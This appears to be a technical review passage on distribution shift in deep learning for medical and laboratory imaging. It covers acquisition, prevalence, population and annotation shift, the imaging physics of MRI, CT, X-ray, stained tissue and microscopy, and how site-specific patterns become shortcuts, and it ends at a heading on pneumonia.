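# Distribution shift and robustness of deep learning under changes of laboratory or measurement conditions

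## What it means for measurement conditions to change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it is later used on. In medicine and laboratory science, it often comes from a change in how the images are made, such as a different hospital, scanner or staining recipe. Deep neural networks, the models behind most automated image analysis, often do worse after such a change, even when the images show the same kinds of cells or organs. A model is robust if it still performs well after the change.

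Changing the scanner can change a network's prediction for the same specimen, as happened with a network for lung cancer. Some mutations in a gene called EGFR make a lung tumour respond to particular drugs, and hospitals normally find them by genetic testing. Lunit, a Korean company, built a network that predicts the mutation from a scanned image of an ordinary stained tissue slide. In the developer's own study, *Deep Learning Predicts EGFR Mutation Status from Histology Images*, Park, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested the network on several collections, including one with 101 specimens scanned on both a Philips and a Roche machine. The two predictions agreed for 91.1% of these specimens. The other nine were classed as mutated on one machine and unmutated on the other, so one of the two predictions must have been wrong each time. These disagreements occurred even though the network had been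 trained on 11,894 slides from at least five scanner models, including other models from both manufacturers.

The effect is not always this large, and it depends on the model as well as the scanner. *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* describes a tool that looks for a DNA-repair defect in bowel cancer, and reports a correlation of 0.98 (1 would be perfect) between its scores for the same slides on a Roche and a Philips scanner. The correlation for the EGFR network was 0.905. Other machine-learning approaches had correlations of 0.82 or less on the same bowel slides.

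### How a network learns, and what a test split measures

A neural network is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It is trained on images labelled with the correct answer. The training program runs an image through the formula, compares the output with the label, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The procedure does not separate the biology from the rest of the image, so if a tint or noise pattern happens to correlate with the answer in the training images, the network's output can come to depend on it. This dependence is called a shortcut.

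Partway through the formula the picture has become a list of numbers, its embedding, and the last steps compute the answer from that list. Many pathology systems take the embedding from a large pretrained network and train only a small final part. A slide scan is too big to process whole, so software cuts it into $K$ tiles $t_1, \dots, t_K$, computes an embedding $f(t_k)$ for each and, in the simplest case, averages them:

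$$h = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(t_k).$$

Among the 14 networks compared by Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, the list runs from 512 to 2,560 numbers. A change of scanner is often visible in it directly. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, plotted slide embeddings as points on a plane, with several scans of each specimen. For four of the five networks they tried, the points gathered by scanner and not by specimen. (Their 323 lung specimens appear to be ones that Park and colleagues also used, so the two studies are not independent evidence.)

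Developers usually check a network by setting aside a random part of their labelled images and scoring the network on that part. Call a set of images made under one set of conditions a domain, and write $R_d(f)$ for the average error of a network $f$ on domain $d$. If a share $w_d$ of the collection comes from domain $d$, the random split estimates

$$\sum_d w_d\,R_d(f).$$

This sum does not include the error at a new hospital, $R_{\text{new}}(f)$. A larger test set makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate still covers only the hospitals that supplied the training data. Such a test is in-distribution. A test on a domain not used in training is out-of-distribution, and it is also an external test if the images come from an institution that supplied no training data.

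Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, show that in-distribution accuracy can be a poor guide to accuracy on slides stained elsewhere. They trained classifiers for 14 soft-tissue tumours and look-alikes on slides from one London hospital. On a random held-out fifth of those slides, accuracy averaged over the diagnoses was 0.939 with a recent pathology network, UNI-v2, and 0.821 with an older design, ResNet50. On slides stained in 74 institutions and scanned on the same make of scanner, accuracy fell to 0.842 and 0.466, a loss of about 10 points for UNI-v2 and more than 35 for ResNet50. The second set came from different patients, so harder cases may account for part of the loss.

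*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives two further reasons to distrust test results. Developers reuse the same test set over many rounds of work, so information about it leaks into their choices. And once a network is in service, its images arrive without correct answers, so a drop in accuracy can be hard or impossible to measure.

### Four ways for two sites to differ

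To pin down what changes between sites, it helps to keep the object apart from its picture. Let $z$ be the physical object (a piece of tissue, a brain), $x$ the image and $y$ the label. Each domain $d$ has its own distribution $P_d(x, y)$, the probability of meeting image $x$ together with label $y$ there. The image is the output of a measurement,

$$x = m_d(z, \varepsilon),$$

where $m_d$ covers everything the laboratory and the instrument do to the object, from cutting and staining to file compression, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Nobody observes $z$ itself.

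Castro and colleagues then ask whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label. Their test is whether the label could have come out differently if someone had edited the image file beforehand. A biopsy result could not: the disease produces the appearance. A tumour outline that a radiologist draws on a scan could. The two cases split the joint distribution differently:

$$\text{label} \to \text{image:}\quad P_d(x,y,z) = P_d(y)\,P_d(z \mid y)\,P_d(x \mid z)$$

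$$\text{image} \to \text{label:}\quad P_d(x,y,z) = P_d(z)\,P_d(x \mid z)\,P_d(y \mid x)$$

Summing over $z$ gives back $P_d(x,y)$. Each kind of shift is a change in one of these factors while the others stay put.

**Acquisition shift** is a change in $P_d(x \mid z)$, in which the same object yields a different image. The nine lung specimens are one example. Another is the change of scanner when a network trained on images from a research 3-tesla MRI scanner is used with a clinic's 1.5-tesla machine.

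**Prevalence shift** is a change in $P_d(y)$, how common each class is. Park and colleagues give an example in which, at a chosen cutoff, their network flags 90% of mutated tumours and clears 73.1% of unmutated ones. If the mutation's prevalence is 22.7%, as in North America, 49.5% of flagged patients carry it. At a prevalence of 50%, which they use for Asian populations, the figure is 77.1%. The difference comes entirely from prevalence, because the network and the images within each class stay the same.

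**Population shift** is a change in $P_d(z)$, the distribution of patients or specimens. For example, a clinic may use a network trained mostly on brain scans of older people to analyze scans of younger people, whose brains differ in size and shape. If the label depends only on the image, the correct mapping from image to label stays the same, and Castro and colleagues consider this the benign case, provided the training data cover the new kinds of patient or specimen.

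**Annotation shift** is a change in $P_d(y \mid x)$, meaning that two sites would label the same image differently. One centre may use a slightly different grading scale, or have trainees do the labelling that senior radiologists do at another. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy other than recalibrating the labels or redoing some of them.

They add a fifth kind, manifestation shift, in which the same disease takes a different physical form. A hospital that sees cancers at a later stage has both manifestation shift and a different patient mix, and the term "population shift" often covers both. They match their terms to those of general machine learning roughly as follows.

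| Kind of shift | What changes | Direction | General name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | $P_d(x \mid z)$ | either | domain shift |
| Prevalence | $P_d(y)$ | label → image | label (or target) shift |
| Population | $P_d(z)$ | image → label | covariate shift |
| Annotation | $P_d(y \mid x)$ | image → label | concept shift |
| Manifestation | $P_d(z \mid y)$ | label → image | conditional shift |

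Usage varies, especially for "covariate shift". *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, lists different scanners as a common cause, whereas Castro and colleagues reserve the term for changes in population. The difference is substantive, because covariate shift in the strict sense means that $P(x)$ changes while $P(y \mid x)$ stays fixed, and a new scanner can change both.

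Suppose one scanner renders tumour nuclei at a brightness of about 90 and normal nuclei at about 130, and a second scanner adds 40 to every pixel. A brightness of 130 then indicates a normal nucleus on the first scanner and a tumour nucleus on the second, so a network that separates the two at 110 will miss every tumour on the second scanner. "Covariate shift" is therefore the wrong name for a change of scanner when the label comes from a biopsy, because the correct label for the same pixel value has changed. The term fits better when the label is an outline that a person draws on the image by a fixed rule.

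The example is crude, but real networks show something like it. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) plotted embeddings of the same tissue, with the same stain, from several scanners. The cloud of points had much the same shape for each scanner, which suggests that changing the scanner shifts the whole cloud by a nearly constant amount.

That plot used PLISM, a dataset built to isolate $m_d$. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes it as covering every combination of 46 tissue types, 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. Even in PLISM, only the scanner comparison holds the object strictly constant. Nobody can stain one section with all 13 protocols, so the stain comparison uses neighbouring sections, which do not contain exactly the same cells.

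Ordinary external tests tend to change several factors at once. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) tested a network that recognises how a laboratory preserved its tissue. The network did far worse at two hospitals whose scanners came from other manufacturers, and the paper attributes the drop to the scanners. But those hospitals also had different patients and laboratories, so the comparison cannot show how much each factor contributed. A study can instead vary the factors separately by design, as *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024) does with image appearance and the mix of cancer grades.

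### The older name: batch effect

Laboratory scientists have long dealt with the same problem in molecular data. Measurements made at different times, under different conditions or in different laboratories form separate batches. *Combining location-and-scale batch effect adjustment with data cleaning by latent factor adjustment* (Hornung, Boulesteix and Causeur, 2016) defines a batch effect as any systematic difference between batches that does not come from the biology under study. *Revisiting batch effect correction* notes that two portions of one blood sample can give visibly different results in two runs. In microscopy, *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* lists instrument calibration, reagent quality and a sample's position on the plate among the causes of batch effects.

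In the notation above, a batch is a domain and a batch effect is a difference in $m_d$, so a batch effect is acquisition shift on a finer scale. A batch may be a single day's run or a whole laboratory. The cell images in *Evaluating batch correction methods for image-based cell profiling* (Arevalo, Su and colleagues, 2024) range from batches that one laboratory prepared over time to batches from different microscopes in several laboratories. In practice, a biologist correcting a batch effect typically has all the batches in hand and wants to compare them, whereas someone building a diagnostic network has to plan for batches that do not exist yet.

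### Measuring performance

Most studies of shift report some of the following five measures.

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the model flags. If 100 tumours carry the mutation and the model flags 90, sensitivity is 0.90. Specificity is the share of negative cases that the model does not flag. If 1,000 tumours are unmutated and the model leaves 731 unflagged, specificity is 0.731. Both depend on the cutoff, the score above which the model flags a case.

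AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) needs no cutoff. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.2, five of the six positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. In its main test set, the EGFR network reached an AUROC of 0.912 on surgical specimens and 0.804 on biopsies, a sign of how much the type of specimen alone can matter.

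Dice overlap applies to segmentation, where the model outlines a region. It is twice the area shared by the model's and the expert's outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. If the model marks 100 pixels, the expert marks 140, and 90 coincide, Dice is 180/240, or 0.75.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of 100 slides, about 80 should be positive. If only 60 are, the gap is 0.2. The expected calibration error averages such gaps over groups of similar predictions, weighted by group size. If the model assigns 0.1 to each of another 100 slides and 10 are positive, the gap for that group is 0, and the expected calibration error over both groups is 0.1.

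Acquisition shift can affect these measures differently. In the brightness example, every tumour nucleus is still darker than every normal one on the second scanner, so AUROC is a perfect 1, but sensitivity at the old cutoff is 0. Thiringer and colleagues found a milder version of this in practice when they scanned 384 breast cancer slides on five machines and ran classifiers for tumour grade and three routine biomarkers on all the scans. AUROC stayed largely the same from scanner to scanner, but calibration shifted, so a fixed cutoff would not mean the same thing on every machine. The effect was more severe for the tissue-preservation network, which had an AUROC of 0.72, well above guessing, but an accuracy of 50% at one of the outside hospitals.

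### Generalisation and adaptation

Methods for coping with shift fall into two groups, depending on what data the developer has and when. In domain generalisation, the developer has labelled images from several domains, sampled from $P_1(x,y), \dots, P_K(x,y)$, and must finish the model before seeing any data from the place where it will be used. *Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images* (2022) describes a public competition that set this problem for counting dividing cells. The training images came from four scanners, and the test images came partly from two of those and partly from scanners not used for training.

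In domain adaptation, developers have some images from the deployment site before the model is used there. These images may be labelled, which takes experts time, or they may be the unlabelled images that a hospital produces every day.

Unlabelled images are samples from $P_{\text{new}}(x)$ only, so they cannot be used to detect a change in grading rules. They also may not be enough to tell other kinds of change apart. If half the nuclei in the brightness example are tumour, mean brightness on the first scanner is 110. A new site with a mean of 120 might have a scanner that adds 10 to every pixel, or it might have the same scanner and three normal nuclei for every tumour nucleus. The images need correcting in the first case, but the same correction would damage good data in the second.

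Generalisation from more varied data and adaptation with a few labels can be hard to tell apart. Chai and colleagues added 121 labelled slides from their multi-hospital collection to the training set, and accuracy on the other 813 slides in that collection rose significantly for four of the seven networks. The added slides and the test slides came from the same collection, so the gain is closer to what adaptation can achieve, and it might be smaller at a hospital outside the collection.

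## How sites, instruments and protocols change an image

The measurement $m_d$ is a chain of physical steps, and each step affects the pixels differently. A change in overall brightness is the mildest effect, because multiplying all pixels by one constant undoes it. Such rescaling cannot undo changes in the contrast between two tissues, the grain of the noise or the sharpness of edges. Every common imaging method can produce all of these changes.

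### Magnetic resonance imaging

In an MRI scanner, a strong magnet lines up hydrogen nuclei, mostly those in water, and a radio pulse knocks them out of line. A coil then picks up the radio signal they emit. The signal fades with a time constant T2, while the alignment regrows with a slower constant T1, and both constants differ from tissue to tissue. The operator chooses the repetition time TR, from one pulse to the next, and the echo time TE, from pulse to readout. For the basic spin-echo sequence, *Ultra-High Contrast MRI* gives the signal as

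$$S = K\rho\,\bigl(1 - e^{-TR/T_1}\bigr)\,e^{-TE/T_2},$$

where $\rho$ is the density of hydrogen nuclei and $K$ is a scaling factor.

The tissue constants for a worked example come from Posselt, Avci and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation of acquisition shifts in T2 weighted fluid-attenuated inversion recovery magnetic resonance images*. In healthy volunteers at 3 tesla they measured a T1 of 999 ms in the brain's white matter and 1,616 ms in its grey matter, with T2 at 94 and 111 ms. Setting $K\rho$ to 1 for both tissues gives these signals:

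| TR (ms) | TE (ms) | White matter | Grey matter | Brighter tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 0.354 | 0.243 | white, by 46% |
| 800 | 10 | 0.495 | 0.357 | white, by 39% |
| 4,000 | 100 | 0.339 | 0.372 | grey, by 10% |

The contrast reverses between the first row and the last. Radiologists call the first image T1-weighted and the last T2-weighted, and are unlikely to confuse them. The difference between the first two rows is easier to miss, because two hospitals could use those settings and both label the result "T1-weighted". To turn one image into the other, software would have to multiply the white-matter signal by 1.40 and the grey-matter signal by 1.47, so it would first have to identify the tissue in each pixel. The percentages are rough, because grey matter holds somewhat more water than white and estimates of T1 vary. *Towards a barrier-free anthropomorphic brain phantom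 for quantitative magnetic resonance imaging* collects literature values for white-matter T1 at 3 tesla that range from 700 to 1,700 ms.

Real archives vary more than this. *Retrospective macromolecular pool fraction mapping from conventional clinical MRI* (2026) sorted 1,237 clinical sessions by their T1-weighted scan and found two different pulse sequences under that name, one of them in versions from two vendors. Posselt and colleagues list public datasets of multiple sclerosis scans that are all labeled FLAIR, a sequence with an extra pulse that suppresses the signal from fluid. Their known echo times range from 68 to 392 ms. The 392 ms value comes from a 3D sequence, and such sequences often use modulated pulses that slow the signal's decay but are not recorded in the file header, so even the known echo times are not strictly comparable.

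Posselt and colleagues used scans of 20 patients to simulate images at 49 combinations of echo time and inversion time (the delay after the extra pulse), then ran two lesion-outlining networks on them. Echo time affected both networks more than inversion time did. Both did worst at short echo times, where lesions stood out less from white matter than in the training images.

The flip angle, which is how far the pulse tips the magnetisation, matters most in gradient-echo sequences. *Model-based multi-parameter mapping* (2021) writes their signal as

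$$S = A\,\sin\alpha\;\frac{1 - e^{-TR/T_1}}{1 - \cos\alpha\;e^{-TR/T_1}}\;e^{-TE/T_2^*},$$

where $A$ is again a scaling factor and $T_2^*$ is a shortened T2 that includes the effect of an uneven magnetic field. With a TR of 20 ms, a negligible echo time and the tissue values above, white matter is 47% brighter than grey at 20 degrees but only 10% brighter at 5 degrees. The radio field that tips the nuclei is never perfectly even, so the true angle drifts across the head and the contrast drifts with it. The receiving coil adds shading of its own, because tissue near the coil gives a stronger signal. *Unified 3D MRI Representations via Sequence-Invariant Contrastive Learning* (2025) models this shading as a factor that multiplies the whole signal equation, whatever the sequence.

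A stronger magnet lengthens T1 but has little effect on T2. O'Reilly and Webb (2021), in *In vivo T1 and T2 relaxation time maps of brain tissue*, measured a T1 of 327 ms in grey matter and 275 ms in white matter in a portable-type 0.05 tesla scanner. They compare these with earlier figures of 1,200 and 650 ms at 1.5 tesla and 1,331 and 832 ms at 3 tesla. If TR stays at 500 ms, the T1 term alone makes white matter brighter than grey by 7% at 0.05 tesla, 57% at 1.5 tesla and 44% at 3 tesla, so the same protocol gives different contrast on different magnets.

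MRI scanners with the same field strength and settings may still produce different images. Yang, Shomal-Zadeh and Gholipour (2025), in *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, explain that vendors use different pulse shapes, readout paths and gradients for clearing leftover signal, which the operator usually cannot see or change. They cite an experiment in which scanners from two vendors ran the same open-source sequence instead of their own. In brain scans, the scanners' disagreement on one measure of white-matter structure fell by 35–50%.

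Pixel values in an ordinary MRI file have no unit. The scanner multiplies the signal by a factor to fit the file format, and Posselt and colleagues note that the header does not record this factor. A pixel value of 400 is therefore meaningful only relative to other pixels in the same scan.

### Computed tomography

A CT scanner measures how strongly each bit of tissue weakens an X-ray beam, a quantity $\mu$, and reports it in Hounsfield units (HU):

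$$\mathrm{HU} = 1000 \times \frac{\mu - \mu_{\text{water}}}{\mu_{\text{water}} - \mu_{\text{air}}}.$$

Any well-calibrated CT scanner gives water a value of 0 and air a value of −1,000. This scale removes the unknown gain and offset that remain part of the variation in MRI. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested networks on another manufacturer's images and found that performance fell least for CT and most for MRI, on average. The fixed scale may explain this result. They suggest that the cause is CT's more standardised acquisition, though they compared different diseases and organs as well as different machines.

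Fixing two points on the CT scale still leaves the readings for other materials dependent on the scanner and its voltage. *Evaluating the use of diagnostic CT with flattening filter free beams* reports scans of one phantom, a test object of known materials, on machines from Toshiba, GE and Philips. At the same tube voltage of 120 kV, the readings for water spanned 10 HU and those for the densest bone insert spanned 50 HU. On the Philips machine, raising the voltage from 100 to 140 kV lowered the bone insert's reading from 1,387 to 1,081 HU, while water's changed by 4 HU. The voltage sets the energy of the X-rays, and calcium's attenuation falls faster with energy than water's, so calibrating on water does not keep bone readings constant. Soft-tissue readings change less. In *Assessing the effect of scanning parameter on the size and density*, artificial lung nodules with a nominal density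 of 100 HU read 109 HU at 80 kV and 92 HU at 120 kV.

After a CT scan, software uses a filter called the reconstruction kernel to compute the image from the raw measurements. A sharp kernel keeps fine edges but also noise, while a smooth one suppresses both. According to *Quantitative Imaging features Improve Discrimination of Malignancy in Pulmonary nodules*, the kernels are proprietary, and manufacturers tuned them to produce images that look good to radiologists. The choice of kernel has a large effect on measurements computed from the image. In *The Effect of CT Scan Parameters*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2019) scanned a chest phantom ten times and reconstructed the data with a standard and a sharp kernel. For the denser nodules, 19 of 20 measures of density and texture differed significantly between the two kernels.

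A thick CT slice averages a small air pocket with the tissue above and below it, so the pocket appears denser than it is. Mohamed, Abd El Bassset and El-Shahawy (2026), in *The Impact of CT Reconstruction Parameters on Emphysema Index Quantification*, reconstructed the same lung scans of 31 patients at twelve slice thicknesses. Readings below −950 HU usually count as emphysema. The median reading in an emphysematous region rose from −996 HU at 0.6 mm to −959 HU at 10 mm. At 0.6 mm, three quarters of the patients' readings were at or below −981.5 HU, well within the emphysema range, but at 10 mm a quarter were at or above −890.5 HU, too high to count as emphysema.

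Dose mainly affects noise. A lower dose means fewer X-ray photons, so random variation grows roughly as one over the square root of the dose. *Standardization of Lung CT Number Using COPD Gene2 Phantom* used doses from 1 to 6 milligray, a range over which noise would change by a factor of about 2.4 if nothing else did. Thinner slices are also noisier because each collects fewer photons. Hospitals cannot simply agree on one protocol, because vendors offer different settings. *Phantom-based evaluation of radiomics feature stability for low-dose CT lung cancer screening* found identical protocols unworkable for this reason across five scanners from three vendors.

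### Plain X-ray, and why vendor processing resists correction

A plain radiograph adds up everything along the beam's path. At each point of the detector the intensity is

$$I = \int I_0(E)\,\exp\!\Bigl(-\int \mu(s,E)\,ds\Bigr)\,dE,$$

where $I_0(E)$ is the beam's spectrum over photon energy $E$ and $s$ runs along the path. A higher tube voltage shifts the spectrum upwards and lowers the contrast of bone against soft tissue. The detector then adds blur and noise: a thicker layer of the material that turns X-rays into light catches more photons, but it also spreads the light further. No equivalent of the Hounsfield scale exists for the result, since the same reading can come from a thick patient with light tissue or a thin one with dense tissue.

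Most archived radiographs have also gone through the manufacturer's software, which evens out brightness, sharpens edges and applies a tone curve. Guo and colleagues observe that the effects of such processing are unknown because it is proprietary. Secrecy is only part of the difficulty. Consider a common form of sharpening, which replaces a pixel $x$ by

$$x' = x + \lambda\,(x - \bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of its neighbours. With $\lambda = 1$, a pixel of 100 among neighbours averaging 80 becomes 120, and the same 100 among neighbours averaging 120 becomes 80. No table that converts one brightness into another can reverse that. Someone who knew $\lambda$ and the size of the neighbourhood could in principle reverse it, but only until the software clips the result. If it stores every value above 255 as 255, the differences among those values are gone for good. The amount of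 sharpening may also depend on the body part, and a software update can change it overnight.

### Stained tissue

A pathology slide undergoes a lot of chemical processing before it is imaged. The laboratory first fixes the tissue, usually in formalin, which links proteins together and stops decay. Tissue begins to break down if fixation is delayed too long, and tissue that freezes too slowly can show holes where large ice crystals formed. A technician then embeds the specimen, cuts sections a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and stains them, most often with haematoxylin, which colours nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colours most other structures pink.

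The dyes absorb light in proportion to their concentration $c$ and the section's thickness $\ell$, so the transmitted light is

$$I = I_0 \times 10^{-\epsilon c \ell},$$

with $\epsilon$ a constant of the dye at each wavelength. Suppose a nucleus in a 4 µm section lets through 50% of red light. In a 5 µm section with the same dye concentration it lets through 42%. A longer bath in haematoxylin raises $c$ for that dye only, and a long alcohol rinse washes eosin out, so the balance between blue and pink shifts as well as the overall darkness. Because the exponents of the two dyes add, software can estimate each one's share, which is the basis of colour unmixing.

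Chai and colleagues built an image collection that nearly isolates the effect of staining. They took one tumour of each of 14 types, cut 4 µm sections from a single block of each, and sent the unstained sections to 30 British hospital laboratories for routine staining. The returned slides were scanned on three makes of scanner, which gave 1,243 images. Because the sections were already fixed and cut to the same nominal thickness, the collection probably understates how much slides differ between hospitals that do all the preparation themselves. Thirty sections also span about 0.12 mm of tissue, enough for the first and last to contain different cells.

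The scanner's lamp and sensor filters affect the image's colour, and its lens affects the sharpness. Its software then balances the colours, applies a tone curve and usually sharpens the image. The stated magnification is only approximate. The scanner that Chai and colleagues used for training samples 0.263 µm per pixel at a nominal 40×, so the same nucleus would be about 5% wider in pixels on a machine that samples 0.25 µm. Compression comes last. JPEG, a common method, divides the image into small blocks, rounds off the fine detail in each and often stores colour at lower resolution than brightness, which removes some chromatin texture.

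### Fluorescence microscopy

In fluorescence microscopy, dyes bind to chosen parts of the cell and glow under light of a particular colour. In large drug-screening experiments, researchers grow cells in plates of 96, 384 or 1,536 small wells, treat each well differently and photograph all the wells automatically.

Here the variation starts before the measurement. *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* says that seeding density (how many cells go into each well) and the growth medium influence the cells' shape, health and growth. These conditions change the object $z$ (crowded cells, for example, are smaller) as well as its picture, so correcting the picture's brightness or colour cannot remove their effects.

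A well's position on the plate also affects the image. Wells at the rim dry out and change temperature faster, and cells there grow differently. The rim holds 36 wells (38%) of a 96-well plate but only about 10% of a 1,536-well plate, so experimenters who discard rim wells lose a much smaller share of the denser plate. If they keep the rim wells and use them for all the replicates of one drug, a network can learn to recognize the rim's effects on cells instead of the drug's.

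A microscope's lamp lights the centre of the view more than the corners. This multiplies the image by a smooth pattern, which software can estimate from many images and divide out. The signal grows in proportion to exposure time until the brightest pixels saturate. Dye strength varies between batches of reagent, and dyes fade under light.

Plate-based cell imaging has a built-in reference that hospital imaging mostly lacks. Each plate normally includes control wells that received no active treatment. *CellFlow* (2025), a model that predicts how treated cells will look, compares treated cells only with controls from the same batch, because whole batches can differ in pixel intensity.

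### Electron microscopy and astronomy

Electron microscopes and telescopes are usually described by the same equation,

$$x = h * z + \varepsilon,$$

in which $h$ is the point-spread function, the blurred spot that the instrument makes of a single point, and $*$ means that every point of the object gets such a spot. In cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, focus largely determines $h$. A change of focus can turn detail of a certain size from dark to bright. The beam also destroys the specimen, so operators use few electrons and the noise $\varepsilon$ swamps the signal in any single picture. How much blur and noise the detector adds depends on whether it counts electrons one by one or converts them to light first.

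Atmospheric turbulence limits the sharpness of a ground-based telescope's images more than the mirror does. An 8-metre mirror could in theory resolve about 0.02 arcseconds in visible light, but turbulence typically spreads a star over half an arcsecond or more. The amount of blur changes from night to night, so the same telescope produces images from a new domain when atmospheric conditions change.

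Researchers in both fields often train networks on simulated images, since nobody can label a real one with the true position of every molecule or the undistorted shape of every distant galaxy. A simulator leaves out effects its programmer did not know about or chose not to include, such as ice contamination, cosmic-ray hits or noise that is correlated between neighbouring pixels. Simulated images can differ from real ones even when the physics is well understood, as in MRI. Posselt and colleagues scanned ten volunteers with five FLAIR settings, simulated four of the scans from the fifth and compared the results with the real scans. The simulated signal was off by up to 19% in white matter and 9% in grey. They think errors in the estimated tissue constants explain most of this, since an error of 1 ms in T2 alone shifts the signal by about 1%.

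### Comparing two sites before training

A developer with images from two sites can learn a good deal before training a model. The first step is to collect the settings used to make each image.

| Modality | Record for every image |
|---|---|
| MRI | vendor, model, software version, field strength, coil, sequence, TR, TE, inversion time, flip angle, voxel size, filters |
| CT | vendor, model, tube voltage, dose, kernel, slice thickness, pixel size, injected contrast agent |
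| X-ray | vendor, detector, tube voltage, exposure, view, processing version, raw or processed |
| Stained tissue | fixation method and time, section thickness, stain protocol and reagent batch, scanner, micrometres per pixel, compression |
| Fluorescence | cell line, seeding density, medium, reagent batch, plate, well, date, lens, exposure |
| Electron microscopy, astronomy | detector, beam energy or colour filter, dose or exposure, focus or atmospheric blur, pixel scale, processing version |

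In radiology, most details of how an image was acquired are recorded in the header of its DICOM file, the standard format for medical images. Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*, warn that headers in large archives are often incomplete or inconsistent. They trained a network to match scans with their headers and used it to flag pairs that disagree. A simpler check also works. If a scan is labelled FLAIR but the cerebrospinal fluid is bright, the label or the scan is wrong, because FLAIR should make that fluid dark.

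The developer should then tabulate each setting against the label as well as the site. If most of the scans with cancer were reconstructed with one kernel and most of the healthy scans with another, a model could learn to use the kernel as a shortcut for predicting the label. Comparing images, however thoroughly, does not make this risk safe to ignore.

The next step is to compare the pixels between sites. The comparison is cleanest when both sites image the same object, such as a phantom, a volunteer who travels between scanners, neighbouring sections of one tissue block, or control wells. If the sites image different patients, a difference may come from the patients, so the developer should at least match them by diagnosis and age and compare the same kind of tissue.

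**Intensity.** Take the pixels inside the tissue, leave out the background, and sort them by brightness. Let $Q_A(u)$ be the brightness below which a share $u$ of site A's pixels fall, and likewise $Q_B(u)$. The average gap between the histograms is

$$W = \int_0^1 \bigl|Q_A(u) - Q_B(u)\bigr|\,du.$$

If site B only adds 10 to every pixel, $W$ is 10. Repeatedly splitting site A's patients into random halves and computing $W$ between the halves gives a baseline for judging whether a gap between sites is large. In a plot of $Q_B$ against $Q_A$, a straight line is consistent with a change of gain and offset, which rescaling can fix. A bend suggests a different tone curve, different tissue contrast or a different mix of tissue, and a pile-up at the highest value means clipping.

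**Noise.** Choose patches that ought to be uniform, such as water in a phantom or bare glass on a slide. Subtract each patch's mean, take the Fourier transform, which splits the remainder into coarse and fine ripples, and average the squared strengths:

$$N(u,v) = \frac{\Delta_x \Delta_y}{n_x n_y}\,\Bigl\langle \bigl|\mathrm{DFT}(x - \bar{x})\bigr|^2 \Bigr\rangle,$$

where $\Delta_x$ and $\Delta_y$ are the pixel sizes, $n_x$ and $n_y$ the patch's dimensions in pixels, and $u$ and $v$ now stand for ripples per millimetre. Two CT kernels can give noise with the same standard deviation but a different spectrum, one fine-grained and the other blotchy, and a network sensitive to texture will respond to the difference.

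To measure resolution, one can plot brightness across a sharp, straight edge. The slope of that profile shows how a single line is blurred, and its Fourier transform, scaled to start at 1, shows how much contrast remains at each spatial frequency. The frequency at which this curve falls to 0.5 is a convenient number to compare, in cycles per millimetre rather than per pixel. A curve that rises above 1 is a sign of artificial sharpening. For CT, *Deep Learning CT Image Restoration using System Blur and Noise Models* (2024) cites a simple method that measures both the noise spectrum and the resolution from a standard accreditation phantom, which many hospitals already own.

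If the sites differ only in resolution, the sharper images can be blurred to match the others, but sharpening the blurred ones amplifies their noise. Agreement on all three measures suggests that the sites' images are similar but does not prove it, because averaging over many patches can hide a faint fixed pattern, such as a sensor's fingerprint, that a network can still detect.

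## Testing whether a model recognises the site

A faint pattern that reveals the scanner can serve as a shortcut if the disease is more common at one training site than at another.

### How a shortcut arises

Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 images, 500 of them from patients with a disease, and hospital B supplies 1,000 with only 50 diseased. Imagine a model that recognises the hospital and nothing else, and gives every image from A a higher score than every image from B. The pooled data contain 550 × 1,450 = 797,500 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. In 475,000 pairs the diseased patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, so the model ranks them correctly. In 25,000 it is the other way round and the ranking is wrong. The remaining 297,500 pairs come from a single hospital and tie, and a tie counts as half:

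$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{475{,}000 + \tfrac12 \times 297{,}500}{797{,}500} \approx 0.78.$$

If a model gives all patients from the same hospital the same score, its AUROC within each hospital is 0.5, because every pair of a diseased and a healthy patient is tied. If it scores patients from hospital A higher than those from hospital B, its AUROC across both hospitals is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(a-b)$, where $a$ is the share of diseased patients who come from A and $b$ is the share of healthy patients who do.

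Ordinary training favours such a shortcut because knowing the hospital really does reduce the error on the pooled data. If the image $x$ reveals the hospital $d$, where a share $\pi_d$ of patients have the disease, Bayes' rule gives the odds of disease as

$$\frac{P(y=1 \mid x)}{P(y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{P_d(x \mid y=1)}{P_d(x \mid y=0)} \times \frac{\pi_d}{1-\pi_d}.$$

The last factor is 1 at A and 1/19 at B, so for the same visible evidence, the most accurate predictor gives odds 19 times higher at A. If the anatomy alone supports an AUROC of 0.80 within each hospital, and the scores follow bell curves, adding this factor raises the pooled AUROC to about 0.90. The factor has no basis at a third hospital, but the network might still apply the value from A or B, depending on which hospital's images the new ones resemble.

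### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

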